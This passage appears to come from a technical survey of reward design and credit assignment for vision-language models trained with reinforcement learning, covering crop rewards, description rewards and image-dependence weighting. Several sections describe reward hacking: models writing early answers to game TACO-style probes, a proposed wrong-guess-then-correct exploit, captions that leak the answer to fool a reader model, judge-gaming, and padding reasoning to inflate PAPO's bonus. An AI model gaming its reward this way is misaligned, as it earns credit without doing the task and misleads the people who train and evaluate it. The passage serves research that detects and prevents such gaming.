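A more direct approach is to score what the crop shows. In *CodeV*, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the crop and judges whether the crop provides useful evidence. It doesn't see the trained model's reasoning or code, so persuasive text there can't affect the score. It is instructed to give huge or cluttered crops lower scores, because the trained model could otherwise use them to include the right object easily. The reward combines the average crop score with the answer score, which has more weight.

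Hou and colleagues compared this reward with others, starting each training run from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows average accuracy on their reasoning and perception benchmarks.

| Reward | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.2% | 67.5% |
| With crop scores from GPT-5-nano | 52.4% | 68.7% |
| With crop scores from Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.2% | 69.7% |

CodeV also cropped relevant objects 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other tool-using models. Its reward measures nearly the same thing, although a different judge did the final scoring. A crop can contain the relevant object even if the model didn't need the crop. The training method still gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a bad crop can earn credit if the rest of the response is good enough.

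### Comparing answers before and after the crop

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, avoid a judge by measuring whether the tool changed the model's answer. Just before the tool call, the training program interrupts the model and makes it give a short answer, $a_1$. It does the same after the model has received the tool's output and reasoned about it, which gives $a_2$. The ordinary answer check scores each one as +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if there is no valid answer. The value of the call is

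$$\Delta = r(a_2) - r(a_1)$$

TACO uses $\Delta$ in two ways. It computes an advantage from $\Delta$ within each group, as GRPO does for rewards, and adds this to the update with a weight of 0.15. It also uses $\Delta$ to decide which parts of the response receive the ordinary advantage from the final answer:

- If the call helped ($\Delta > 0$), the whole response receives it.
- If the call changed nothing ($\Delta = 0$), only the text before the call receives it.
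- If the call misled the model ($\Delta < 0$), only the call and the text after it receive it, and the advantage based on $\Delta$ doesn't apply.

Suppose a model is asked for the number on a green door in a photograph of a street, and the answer is 27. The model produces four correctly formatted rollouts. One crop shows the door clearly, one shows a tree, one shows a neighbor's door, and one is too blurry to help.

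The final answers score +1, +1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ordinary advantages equal the scores. The values of $\Delta$ are +2, 0, −2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The helpful crop's advantage from $\Delta$ is 2/1.41 = 1.41, which adds 0.15 × 1.41 = 0.21.

| Crop | Answer before | Answer after | $\Delta$ | GRPO, whole response | TACO, text before the crop | TACO, crop and text after |
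|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 21 | 27 | +2 | +1 | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| Useless | 27 | 27 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Misleading | 27 | 29 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blurry | 21 | 21 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

GRPO rewards the crop of the tree, while TACO gives it nothing. TACO also protects the correct reading that came before the misleading crop. (These values follow the formula in the paper. In its pseudocode, the text after the crop always receives the ordinary advantage, which would be +1 in the useless case and −1 in the blurry one.)

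Feng and colleagues show how a model can game such probes. In one variant, they rewarded the sum of the two probe scores instead of the difference. The model could then increase its reward by writing its answer early, because both probes would copy it. Its score on the final answer rose fastest at first but ended below ordinary GRPO's. Taking the difference removes this incentive, because an early answer raises both scores equally.

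Rewarding the difference allows another exploit, which the paper doesn't discuss. A model that can already answer correctly without the crop could earn $\Delta = +2$ by writing a wrong guess before the crop and correcting it afterward. The paper justifies its reward partly by a theorem about rewards based on progress between states. But the theorem requires the reward to count every change, including any drop in the first probe's score caused by the text before the crop. TACO counts only the change after that point, so a model can increase its reward by lowering the first probe's score. The small weight on $\Delta$ limits the incentive, and the paper reports no case of this happening.

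TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of its kind, though the models also differ in training data. On five of the benchmarks, TACO scored 72.0%. This fell to 70.0% when every token received the ordinary advantage, and to 67.5% when the reward used the sum of the probe scores instead of their difference. The larger drop shows how harmful the sum is, but measuring how much the difference helps would require a run with no probe reward. TACO also answered V\* questions in 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for its most accurate rival, which fits the claim that it makes fewer wasted calls.

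### Crediting only the choice of crop

Observation Policy Optimization, the method in *Learning Where to Look*, gives the tokens that choose a crop their own advantage. It starts with two ordinary rollouts and finds the points where the model was unusually uncertain about where to crop. At those points, it keeps the text before the crop and samples other crops, discarding any that overlap too much, for up to eight rollouts in total. A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and each crop, and scores the crop +1 if it shows enough evidence, 0 if it shows some and −1 if it doesn't show enough.

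The method compares each crop's score only with the scores of alternative crops from the same starting text. The resulting advantage applies to the tokens for the box, its label and the choice of image, while all other tokens keep the ordinary advantage. If the model crops the green door and then misreads the number, the crop can still earn credit. TACO would give it none, because the answer didn't improve.

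The paper compares the method with GRPO using a DeepEyes-style reward, on the same data and models. The table also includes a version that keeps the branching but applies the evidence score to the whole response.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-2B | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO | 82.7% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Branching, evidence score for the whole response | 83.8% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
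| Full method | 85.9% | 78.4% | 76.4% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here that where credit is placed matters, since both versions use branching and evidence scores. The full method scores about two to three points higher on all three benchmarks. The difference on V\* is only four questions, but the two HR-Bench tests have 800 questions each.

The larger gap between GRPO and the full method on HR-Bench 4K is less certain, because the paper reports the same overall score and subscores on that benchmark for GRPO with this model and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This could be a copying error. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the full method beat GRPO by 2.6 to 3.1 points on the three benchmarks.

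This comparison nearly tests Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but it measures accuracy rather than how much the model relies on visual input. Running the random-crop audit on both trained models would show whether better credit assignment also increases that reliance.

### Agents that operate screens

Agents that operate a computer or phone from screenshots have the same problem over many more steps. A single success signal at the end may cover dozens of clicks. Suppose a task takes 20 clicks, each has a 97% chance of being right, and any wrong click ruins the task. The agent succeeds 54% of the time. A failed attempt contains 1.3 wrong clicks on average, so about 93% of the clicks blamed for failure were right.

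The remedies for cropping don't transfer easily to agents that operate apps and websites. TACO can check the model's answer before and after a crop, but an agent halfway through changing a delivery address has no answer to check. TACO also treats several tool calls as one, so it would not show which click went wrong. Sampling alternatives from a shared starting point would work in principle, but the training system would have to restore the screen and the underlying system to the same state each time. That is feasible in a simulated app, but not on a live website after the agent has sent a message or placed an order.

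## Rewarding the model for what it reports seeing

Most responses to image questions contain no tool call to score, and some don't describe the image. Several methods therefore require the model to include a marked description of what it sees, which they score separately from the final answer. A response with a good description but a wrong answer can then receive some reward for the description.

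The hard part is deciding which descriptions are good, because the answer key doesn't include any and every picture has many acceptable ones. Some methods test whether a reader who can't see the image could answer the question from the description. Others compare the model's description with facts another model already collected.

### Answering from the description alone

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, found that ordinary GRPO led a small model to write short, empty reasoning. This was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. They had the model, a three-billion-parameter Qwen, write a detailed caption first, then its reasoning, then its answer. To score the caption, the language part of the same model receives the question and the caption without the image, and tries to answer. The reward is

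$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c$$

where $r_a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_f$ is 1 for the right layout and $r_c$ is 1 if the caption led to the correct answer. On the K8 question, "the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1)" would earn the caption reward, and "a plot with several labelled points" would not.

The table separates the effect of writing a caption from the effect of rewarding it. The team trained on questions about charts for the first two benchmarks and about photographs for the other two.

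| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with captions | GRPO with rewarded captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| MathVision | 19.1% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| MMStar | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| MMBench | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

Requiring a caption produced more than half of the improvement over GRPO on every benchmark, and rewarding the caption added about two more points. The full method also gradually relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a constant penalty, it scored about 61% on MathVista, below the version with unrewarded captions.

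*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Vision-SR1, which uses nearly the same test but gives the description as much weight as the answer. The model responds once with access to the image, then tries the question again using only its own description. Removing the description reward lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 52.9% to 51.5% for a three-billion-parameter model, and from 58.8% to 57.7% for a seven-billion-parameter one.

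Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't get the answer from that model's description. They report that the description reward lowered this rate from 7.6% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 7.9% to 6.7% for the larger one. But the smaller model's results on the individual benchmarks average about 5.7% without the reward and 5.8% with it, so its rate didn't really drop. The larger model's drop comes entirely from MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. Its average over the other seven benchmarks rose slightly. The reward made the models a little more accurate, but there isn't much evidence that it did so by making them base their answers on their descriptions.

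Both methods test the model's descriptions by having the model itself read them, which is a weakness. Wu and colleagues found that when the model gets only one attempt, this test is about as noisy as the ordinary answer reward.

### Comparing the response with known facts

Perception-R1, the method of Xiao and colleagues, replaces the test with a list of visual facts for each training problem. The team made the lists in two steps:

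1. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems from Geometry3K, and the team kept the 1,442 problems with correct solutions.
2. A text model extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10" or "GE is perpendicular to DF". In a manual check, 96% of the facts were accurate.

During training, a judge model compares the response with each fact, and the perception reward is the share of facts that the response states correctly. If the list for the K8 plot were "K8 is the lowest point" and "K8 is at (−1, −1)", a response that called K8 the lowest point but put it at (1, −1) would get a reward of one half. The judge checks for statements rather than single words, so it can reject empty mentions like those that passed the keyword check of Yao and colleagues.

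With everything else unchanged, the reward raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.7% to 53.0%. Changing its weight from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels the weight when the rollouts in a group differ only in their perception rewards.

The judge's quality mattered more. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). The perception reward rose quickly and leveled off, so the model had probably learned to get high scores from the judge rather than to read diagrams.

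The formula also rewards correct facts without penalizing invented ones, a problem that a better judge wouldn't fix. The detection reward that ignored false alarms had a similar flaw. A model could list many plausible lengths and angles so that some of them match the correct ones. The team found that the reward made responses more repetitive and added a penalty for repeated phrases, but this doesn't discourage inventing new facts.

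### A checklist of simple questions

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents PEARL, a method that avoids judging free text. GPT-4.1 turns each training question into a checklist of simple questions about the picture, with short answers that a program can check. The checklist for the K8 plot might include "How many points are there?" and "Where is K8?" The model answers the whole list five times without reasoning, and $\bar R_p$ is the average share it gets right.

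PEARL uses the checklist in two ways. The model trains on its checklist answers directly, with their own advantages and a weight of 0.1. The average score also acts as a gate for the original question. If $\bar R_p$ is zero, training skips the question. Otherwise, it multiplies the advantage of every rollout for that question by

$$\min(\bar R_p,\ 0.5)$$

This gate is loose. With four checklist questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 opens it, and scores above one half all have the same effect. The multiplier is the same for every rollout in the group, so it changes how much the model learns from a question but not which rollouts get the credit. Because the checklist answers come from separate rollouts, a model could locate K8 correctly on the checklist, misread it while solving the problem, and still earn reward for a lucky answer.

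The results suggest that the extra training on simple questions matters more than the gate. For a seven-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 44.2% on six benchmarks, and PEARL averaged 47.9%. When Zhang and colleagues set the weight on the checklist answers to zero, PEARL's average fell to 44.8%. Adding the gate and the multiplier to a version already trained on the checklist raised the average by less, from 46.7% to 47.9%.

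In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on Geometry3K checklists alone, without the original problems. Its average score rose from 40.1% to 42.4%, close to the 43.0% it reached by training on the problems themselves. Training on both raised it to 45.4%. Using longer checklists based on detailed descriptions of each image gave an average of 45.5%, compared with 47.9% for shorter ones based on what each problem required.

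### A stronger reader

MoCA (modality-aware credit assignment), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also tests whether a question can be answered from a description, but uses a separate model to answer it. The model in training alternates between recognition blocks, where it reports what it sees, and thinking blocks. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, then receives the question and the recognition blocks, without the image or the thinking blocks. The perception reward $R_P$ is 1 if Qwen answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. MoCA penalizes very long descriptions so that the model in training can't earn the reward by transcribing everything in the image.

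A strong reader makes failures easier to interpret. On the hard-to-solve question from earlier, where half of the model's perceptions were sufficient, 37.5% of its failures followed a sufficient perception. If an outside reader succeeded 95% of the time with a sufficient description and never without one, that share would be 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. A failure would then be strong evidence that the description was insufficient. This avoids the ambiguity that Xiong and colleagues proved, because we would know the reader's skill with near certainty.

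The actual reader is less reliable than that. Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 979 descriptions was enough to work out the correct answer, then compared the majority verdict with the reader's result.

| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reader answered correctly | 550 | 44 |
| Reader answered incorrectly | 90 | 295 |

In 86.3% of cases, the reader's success or failure matched people's judgment of whether the description was sufficient. The reader succeeded with 86% of the descriptions that people considered sufficient and 13% of the others. People considered the description sufficient in 23% of the cases where the reader failed.

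The annotators saw the correct answer but not the image, so this test doesn't show whether the descriptions were true. If a model invents a detail that happens to lead to the right answer, both the annotators and the reader would count the description as sufficient.

### How MoCA divides the blame

MoCA adds the two rewards and subtracts the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation:

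$$R = R_O + \lambda R_P,\qquad A = R - \bar R$$

Here $R_O$ is the reward for the final answer. When the answer is wrong, the method changes the advantage of the words in the recognition blocks:

- If the description was sufficient ($R_P = 1$), they receive $A + \alpha_{\text{protect}}|A|$.
- If it was insufficient ($R_P = 0$), they receive $A - \alpha_{\text{punish}}|A|$.

The four rollouts for the K8 question show the effect. Rollouts A, B and D place K8 correctly, so the reader should succeed with their descriptions, while rollout C misreads K8's x-coordinate. If we set $\lambda$ and both $\alpha$ factors to 0.5 for simplicity, the total rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.875.

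| Rollout | $R_O$ | $R_P$ | Advantage, reasoning and answer | Advantage, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| B: takes the wrong coordinate, but gets the right answer | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| D: drops the minus sign | 0 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.1875 |
| C: misreads K8 | 0 | 0 | −0.875 | −1.3125 |

Rollout D's correct description now receives a much smaller penalty than rollout C's misreading. With the values Wang and colleagues used ($\lambda$ = 0.3 and both factors 0.2), the correct description would get −0.34 and the misreading −0.87.

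Several misattributions remain. D's description is correct but still gets a negative advantage, and B's mistaken reasoning gets full credit because nothing checks it. The adjustment also leaves reasoning words unchanged, so C's reasoning, which follows correctly from its misreading, gets −0.875, while D's faulty reasoning gets only −0.375. Adding the perception reward to the whole response has shifted blame toward C's sound reasoning.

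The adjustment also doesn't apply to right answers. If rollout B had reached −1 from a description that the reader couldn't use, the average reward would be 0.75, and the insufficient description would still get +0.25.

### What the perception reward improved

The ablations compare the full method with one version that uses only the answer reward and another that adds the perception reward but gives every word the same advantage. All three use the same data and the same seven-billion-parameter model.

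| Version | V\* | HR-Bench | InfoVQA | SlideVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 79.7% | 70.1% | 82.3% | 54.1% | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| Perception reward, shared advantage | 83.1% | 72.5% | 84.3% | 56.3% | 54.6% | 74.1% |
| Full MoCA | 86.6% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 58.3% | 54.8% | 73.8% |

On V\*, the test of small details in photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.6%. About half of the gain came from adding the perception reward and half from adjusting the advantages. V\* has only 191 questions, so each half is six or seven more correct answers, but the other three tests of detail and document reading show the same pattern.

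Scores on MMMU and MathVista did not improve. Wang and colleagues say this is because reasoning benchmarks usually don't require complex perception. That explanation seems to conflict with the findings of Xiao and colleagues, who looked at 50 MathVista failures by a model of the same size, trained on final answers, and attributed 39 of them to perception. Perhaps many of these errors involve diagrams that the model misreads every time. If no description in a group passes the reader's test, they all get a perception reward of zero, and the model can't learn from it which reading is better.

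### Several lines of reasoning from one description

Perception-Correction Distillation, the method of Xiong and colleagues, uses no outside reader. The model writes two descriptions of the image, then four separate lines of reasoning from each. A description's Perception Success Rate (PSR) is the share of its four lines of reasoning that end in a right answer.

Since a low rate is ambiguous on its own, the method also consults a teacher, a larger multimodal model that rates how likely each word of the description is. The disagreement $D$ is the average gap between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities for these words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The two signals combine as

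$$d = (1-\text{PSR})\,D,\qquad w = \frac{1+d}{\text{average of }(1+d)\text{ in the batch}}$$

The weight $w$ isn't a reward. It sets how strongly training pushes the words of that description toward the teacher's predictions. The reasoning learns separately, from the ordinary answer check. Suppose a batch contains four descriptions:

| Description | PSR | $D$ | $d$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
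| Fails, and the teacher disagrees | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Fails, but the teacher agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Succeeds, though the teacher disagrees | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Succeeds, and the teacher agrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

A description gets extra correction only when it leads to failure and the teacher disagrees with it. When the teacher agrees with a description that leads to failure, the problem is probably in the reasoning. When the teacher disagrees with a description that leads to success, it may just prefer different wording. The correction weights always average 1, so extra correction for one description means less for the others.

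Xiong and colleagues trained two student models on Geometry3K and averaged each one's accuracy over eight benchmarks. They compared the method with plain distillation, which follows the teacher equally everywhere. For the smaller student, they also compared it with DAPO, which uses only the answer reward.

| Training | 2-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 56.9% |
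| DAPO | 46.6% | not tested |
| Plain distillation | 44.5% | 56.9% |
| Perception-Correction Distillation | 47.3% | 61.2% |

For the smaller student, the method beat DAPO by only 0.7 points. The larger student improved by 4.3 points, but without a DAPO run for comparison, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the teacher and how much from rewarding right answers.

An ablation with the smaller student, on six benchmarks other than the training set, is more informative. The full method averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.7% for DAPO. Weighting all descriptions equally lowered the average to 47.1%, so following the teacher everywhere did some harm, while concentrating on likely misreadings gave a small benefit. Sampling a separate description for each line of reasoning, instead of sampling several lines of reasoning from a shared description, gave 48.4%.

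These differences come from single training runs, and one experiment suggests that the noise is considerable. With eight responses per question, the Geometry3K score was 40.3% with one description, 43.6% with two (each with four lines of reasoning), 39.7% with four and 41.4% with eight. There is no obvious reason for four to be the worst. The paper's scores also conflict, because the smaller student's scores in the main comparison are identical to the ablation's scores for a variant that corrects only the most image-dependent words.

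The method relies on the teacher reading images more accurately than the student. If both misread a label in the same way, they agree, so the error gets no extra correction. This could be common here, since the students and teachers all belong to the Qwen3-VL family. A confidently wrong teacher is worse. If the student described the image correctly but then reasoned poorly, the method would treat the description as a misreading, and training would push the student toward the teacher's error. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

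Perception-R1 gets its facts from Gemini and PEARL gets its checklist from GPT-4.1, so the outside model's mistakes carry over into both. Perception-R1 removes some of these mistakes by keeping only Gemini's correct solutions. MoCA's reader never sees the image, so it can't share a visual error with the trained model, but it also can't detect a visual error that leaves the answer unchanged.

### When the description contains the answer

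A model can pass the reader's test by putting its answer in the description. Xia and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a model with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. It wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty.

So their reader must check the caption for answers, explanations and words such as "therefore". If it finds any, it must reply "Hacking Sample" instead of answering, and the caption receives no reward. This should catch explicit reasoning, but it may miss a caption such as "the lowest point has an x-coordinate of −1", which looks like a description but also gives the answer.

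An example response from MoCA has the same problem. The question asks which of four company logos doesn't appear in a set of slides, and the model writes in its recognition block that AWS doesn't appear anywhere. The answer was right, but the reader only had to copy it. Perception is nearly the whole task for a question like this, so it's hard to write a useful description that doesn't include the answer.

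Leakage undermines MoCA's division of blame. If every description ended with the model's answer, the reader would copy it and $R_P$ would always equal $R_O$. In the K8 example, rollout D's perception score would fall from 1 to 0. The total rewards would be 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. D's description, which reads K8 correctly, would get −1.125 instead of −0.1875, a larger penalty than the −0.5 it would get from the answer reward alone.

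Perception-R1 and PEARL are less vulnerable because they check facts other than the final answer. The reader's test could do the same by asking a second question about the same picture, such as the y-coordinate of the lowest point. A description that contained only the answer to the first question would then fail, but the model would have to describe more than its own question requires.

### Pictures that are hard to put into words

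Some images are hard to describe in text. Wang and colleagues give mazes as an example, but argue that explicit reasoning depends on particular facts, such as whether a slope is positive, and that a model can write these down. This seems right for charts and documents, but less convincing for tasks such as matching textures or judging whether an object would fit through a gap, where a model might answer correctly from the image without being able to explain what it used.

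On such questions, the reader's test can encourage leakage. Suppose four Vision-SR1 rollouts all answer correctly, but their descriptions are too vague to pass the test. They all earn the same reward, so training changes nothing. If one of them then includes the answer in its description, it earns 2 while the others earn 1, ignoring the format term. Its advantage is +0.75 and theirs is −0.25. Because no honest description passes, training favors the leak.

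Li and colleagues acknowledge that converting an image to text loses information, and suggest that future work reward the model's internal visual representations directly. That would avoid the loss but give up the readable description that makes these methods easy to check.

### Good descriptions and bad reasoning

In most of these methods, the model still has access to the image while it reasons, so it can describe the image correctly and then contradict or ignore that description.

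Just, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *More Than the Final Answer*, measured how often responses with right answers contained wrong solutions. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a description reward from GPT-4o, which sees the image and checks that the description is accurate and sufficient. This can catch invented details that a reader without the image would miss. One version added the description reward to the answer reward, while a stricter version gave a right answer no reward unless the description also passed. GPT-4o then judged the reasoning in the training rollouts against the image and the question.

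| Reward | Right answers with a wrong solution | Accuracy on HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| Description reward added | 33.4% | 47.3% |
| Right answer counts only with a good description | 33.2% | 47.2% |

The description reward helped, particularly on HallusionBench, where answer-only training had lowered accuracy from 43.8%. But a third of the correct answers still came with a wrong solution. Requiring a good description worked no better than adding the two rewards, which suggests that much of the remaining problem arises after the model describes the image.

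The effect of the reward may be smaller than the table shows. GPT-4o both provided the reward and judged the solutions. The answer-only model also didn't have to write a description, so some of the improvement could come from the format, as it did in *Visionary-R1*.

Just and colleagues treated reasoning as a separate problem and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 worked solutions to text-only mathematics and coding problems before the reinforcement learning. With the stricter reward, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on HallusionBench from 47.2% to 55.9%, and the average over five benchmarks from 67.2% to 68.8%. They didn't report how often this version reached right answers through wrong solutions, so it's unclear whether the extra training made the model use its descriptions more faithfully.

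## Giving more credit to words that depend on the image

Perception rewards usually need a judge, a reader or a list of facts. Another group of methods needs fewer resources. These methods estimate how much each word depends on the image, without checking what the model reports, and most of them give the dependent words more weight in training. In a response to the K8 question, "(−1, −1)" should depend heavily on the plot, while "The question wants" would be much the same without it.

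### Measuring dependence

The most common measure compares the model's predictions for the next token with the image intact and with a damaged copy. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, define the dependence of token $t$ as

$$S_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid I,q,o_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid I',q,o_{<t})\big)$$

where $I$ is the image, $I'$ the damaged copy, $q$ the question and $o_{<t}$ the response so far. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart.

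Suppose the model is about to write K8's x-coordinate, and only −1 and 1 are possible. It gives −1 a probability of 90% when it sees the plot and 50% when it sees the damaged copy. The score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the model misreads the plot and gives the wrong number, 1, a probability of 90%, the score is also 0.37. The score measures how much the image changed the prediction, whether or not the change was an improvement.

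To damage the image, PAPO and *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) hide a random 60% of its patches, while other teams use a plain white image. On diagram problems, Huang and colleagues found that most tokens scored low and that the high-scoring ones were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives.

Other measures don't need a damaged copy of the image. Jiao and colleagues add up each token's attention to the image, after correcting for its position. The words that score highest include "calculate", "given" and "assume", which have little to do with what a picture shows. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal representation of each token with its representations of the image. The words that score highest on this measure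 are mostly shapes and spatial terms, which is closer to what one would expect.

### PAPO's bonus for using the image

Wang and colleagues developed PAPO after tracing most of their model's errors to perception. It adds a dependence bonus to the GRPO objective:

$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}\big]-\eta_1 H\big[\pi_\theta\big]-\eta_2 H\big[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}\big]$$

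Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with the full image and $\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}$ is the same model with the masked image. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the strength of each term. The bonus applies to every token of every response, right or wrong. PAPO therefore encourages the model to depend on the image through a separate bonus, without changing the advantages.

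Training estimates the divergence as $r-\log r-1$, where $r$ is the probability of the sampled text with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image. The estimate is zero at $r=1$ and rises in both directions, to 0.31 at $r=2$ and 0.19 at $r=0.5$. Text that the image makes less likely therefore also gets a bonus.

The table shows average accuracy on the paper's benchmarks.

| Model and method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
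|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

The paper reports these as relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%. The largest gain is over a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. With an added entropy penalty, DAPO reached 62.3%, less than a percentage point below PAPO.

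The gain over GRPO at seven billion parameters is also less impressive than it looks. More than half of it comes from one synthetic counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model alone brought GRPO to 61.3%. PAPO helped the three-billion-parameter model more, staying about three points ahead of GRPO when neither method had the drift penalty.

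The team also followed up on 60 questions where the GRPO model had misread the image. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly, still misread the image on 24%, and made other kinds of errors on 25%. A second GRPO run would probably have answered some of them correctly too, so the 41% overstates PAPO's effect.

### How the bonus can go wrong

The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it without reading images any better. Wang and colleagues saw this happen. The model began to fill its reasoning with irrelevant words and numbers, and its accuracy collapsed. The divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in an ordinary GRPO model. This is reward hacking, although the model exploited a term in the objective instead of the verifier's score.

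Larger models were more prone to collapse. Without the entropy terms, a $\gamma$ of 0.02 was safe for the 3B model but made the 7B model collapse. Entropy rose during the collapse with both the full and the masked image, so the team penalized both entropies. This kept the 7B model stable and produced its best score. But at $\gamma=0.04$, even the 3B model collapsed with both penalties, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%.

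### Training on the most dependent words

VPPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, gives the advantage only to the 40% of tokens in each response that depend most on the image. It also multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and rises with the response's average dependence.

The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Tokens that receive the advantage | Accuracy |
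|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0% |
| A random 40% | 54.8% |
| The 20% the model was least certain about | 56.0% |
| The 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1% |
| The same 40%, with the response factor (full VPPO) | 57.5% |

Ignoring 60% of the tokens at random made almost no difference, so the gain comes from which tokens VPPO keeps. With a 32-billion-parameter model, VPPO beat DAPO by a smaller margin, 64.6% to 63.5%.

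AT-RL, which Jiao and colleagues published in February 2026, keeps every token but weights them differently. It groups tokens with similar attention patterns, then multiplies each group's advantage by that group's share of the response's total attention to the image. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 50.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy on MathVerse to 36.8%, below the untrained model's 39.6%.

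Neither method did as well in a later comparison on newer models. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both against its own method, OVC, and against GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| GSPO | 58.7% | 61.6% |
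| VPPO | 58.7% | 62.9% |
| AT-RL | 58.4% | ran out of memory |
| OVC | 60.7% | 64.0% |

A team may tune competing methods less carefully than its own. Still, the results suggest that the original gains depend partly on the model and the baseline.

### Rewarding growth in confidence

Dependence alone doesn't show whether a step was useful. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, add a signal that bears on this. After each reasoning step, the training program computes the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer. The step's gain is

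$$g_k=\log\pi(Y\mid I,q,h_{1:k})-\log\pi(Y\mid I,q,h_{1:k-1})$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer and $h_{1:k}$ the reasoning up to step $k$. A step that makes the right answer more likely has a positive gain. The method adds discounted gains from later steps to get a return $G_k$.

PACR, an earlier method for text models, rescales the returns of all steps together, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

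$$A_k=\frac{G_k-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}$$

With images, this can drown out the visual steps. They make up only about 30% of the reasoning, so textual steps tend to set the minimum and maximum. Suppose a group of responses to the K8 question contains these five steps:

| Step | Type | Return | Scaled together | Scaled by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "K8 is at (−1, −1)" | Visual | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1 |
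| "The plot has labelled points" | Visual | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "The x-coordinate is the first number, −1" | Textual | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The question asks for the x-coordinate" | Textual | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "So the answer is 1" | Textual | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When all steps are scaled together, the useful observation scores only 0.10 higher than the vague one. PDCR scales each type of step separately, which widens the gap to 1. The final advantage is 0.7 times the ordinary advantage plus 0.3 times this scaled value, so the scaled value's contribution to the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.30. The textual steps' scaled values don't change, because textual steps already had both the highest and lowest values when all steps were scaled together.

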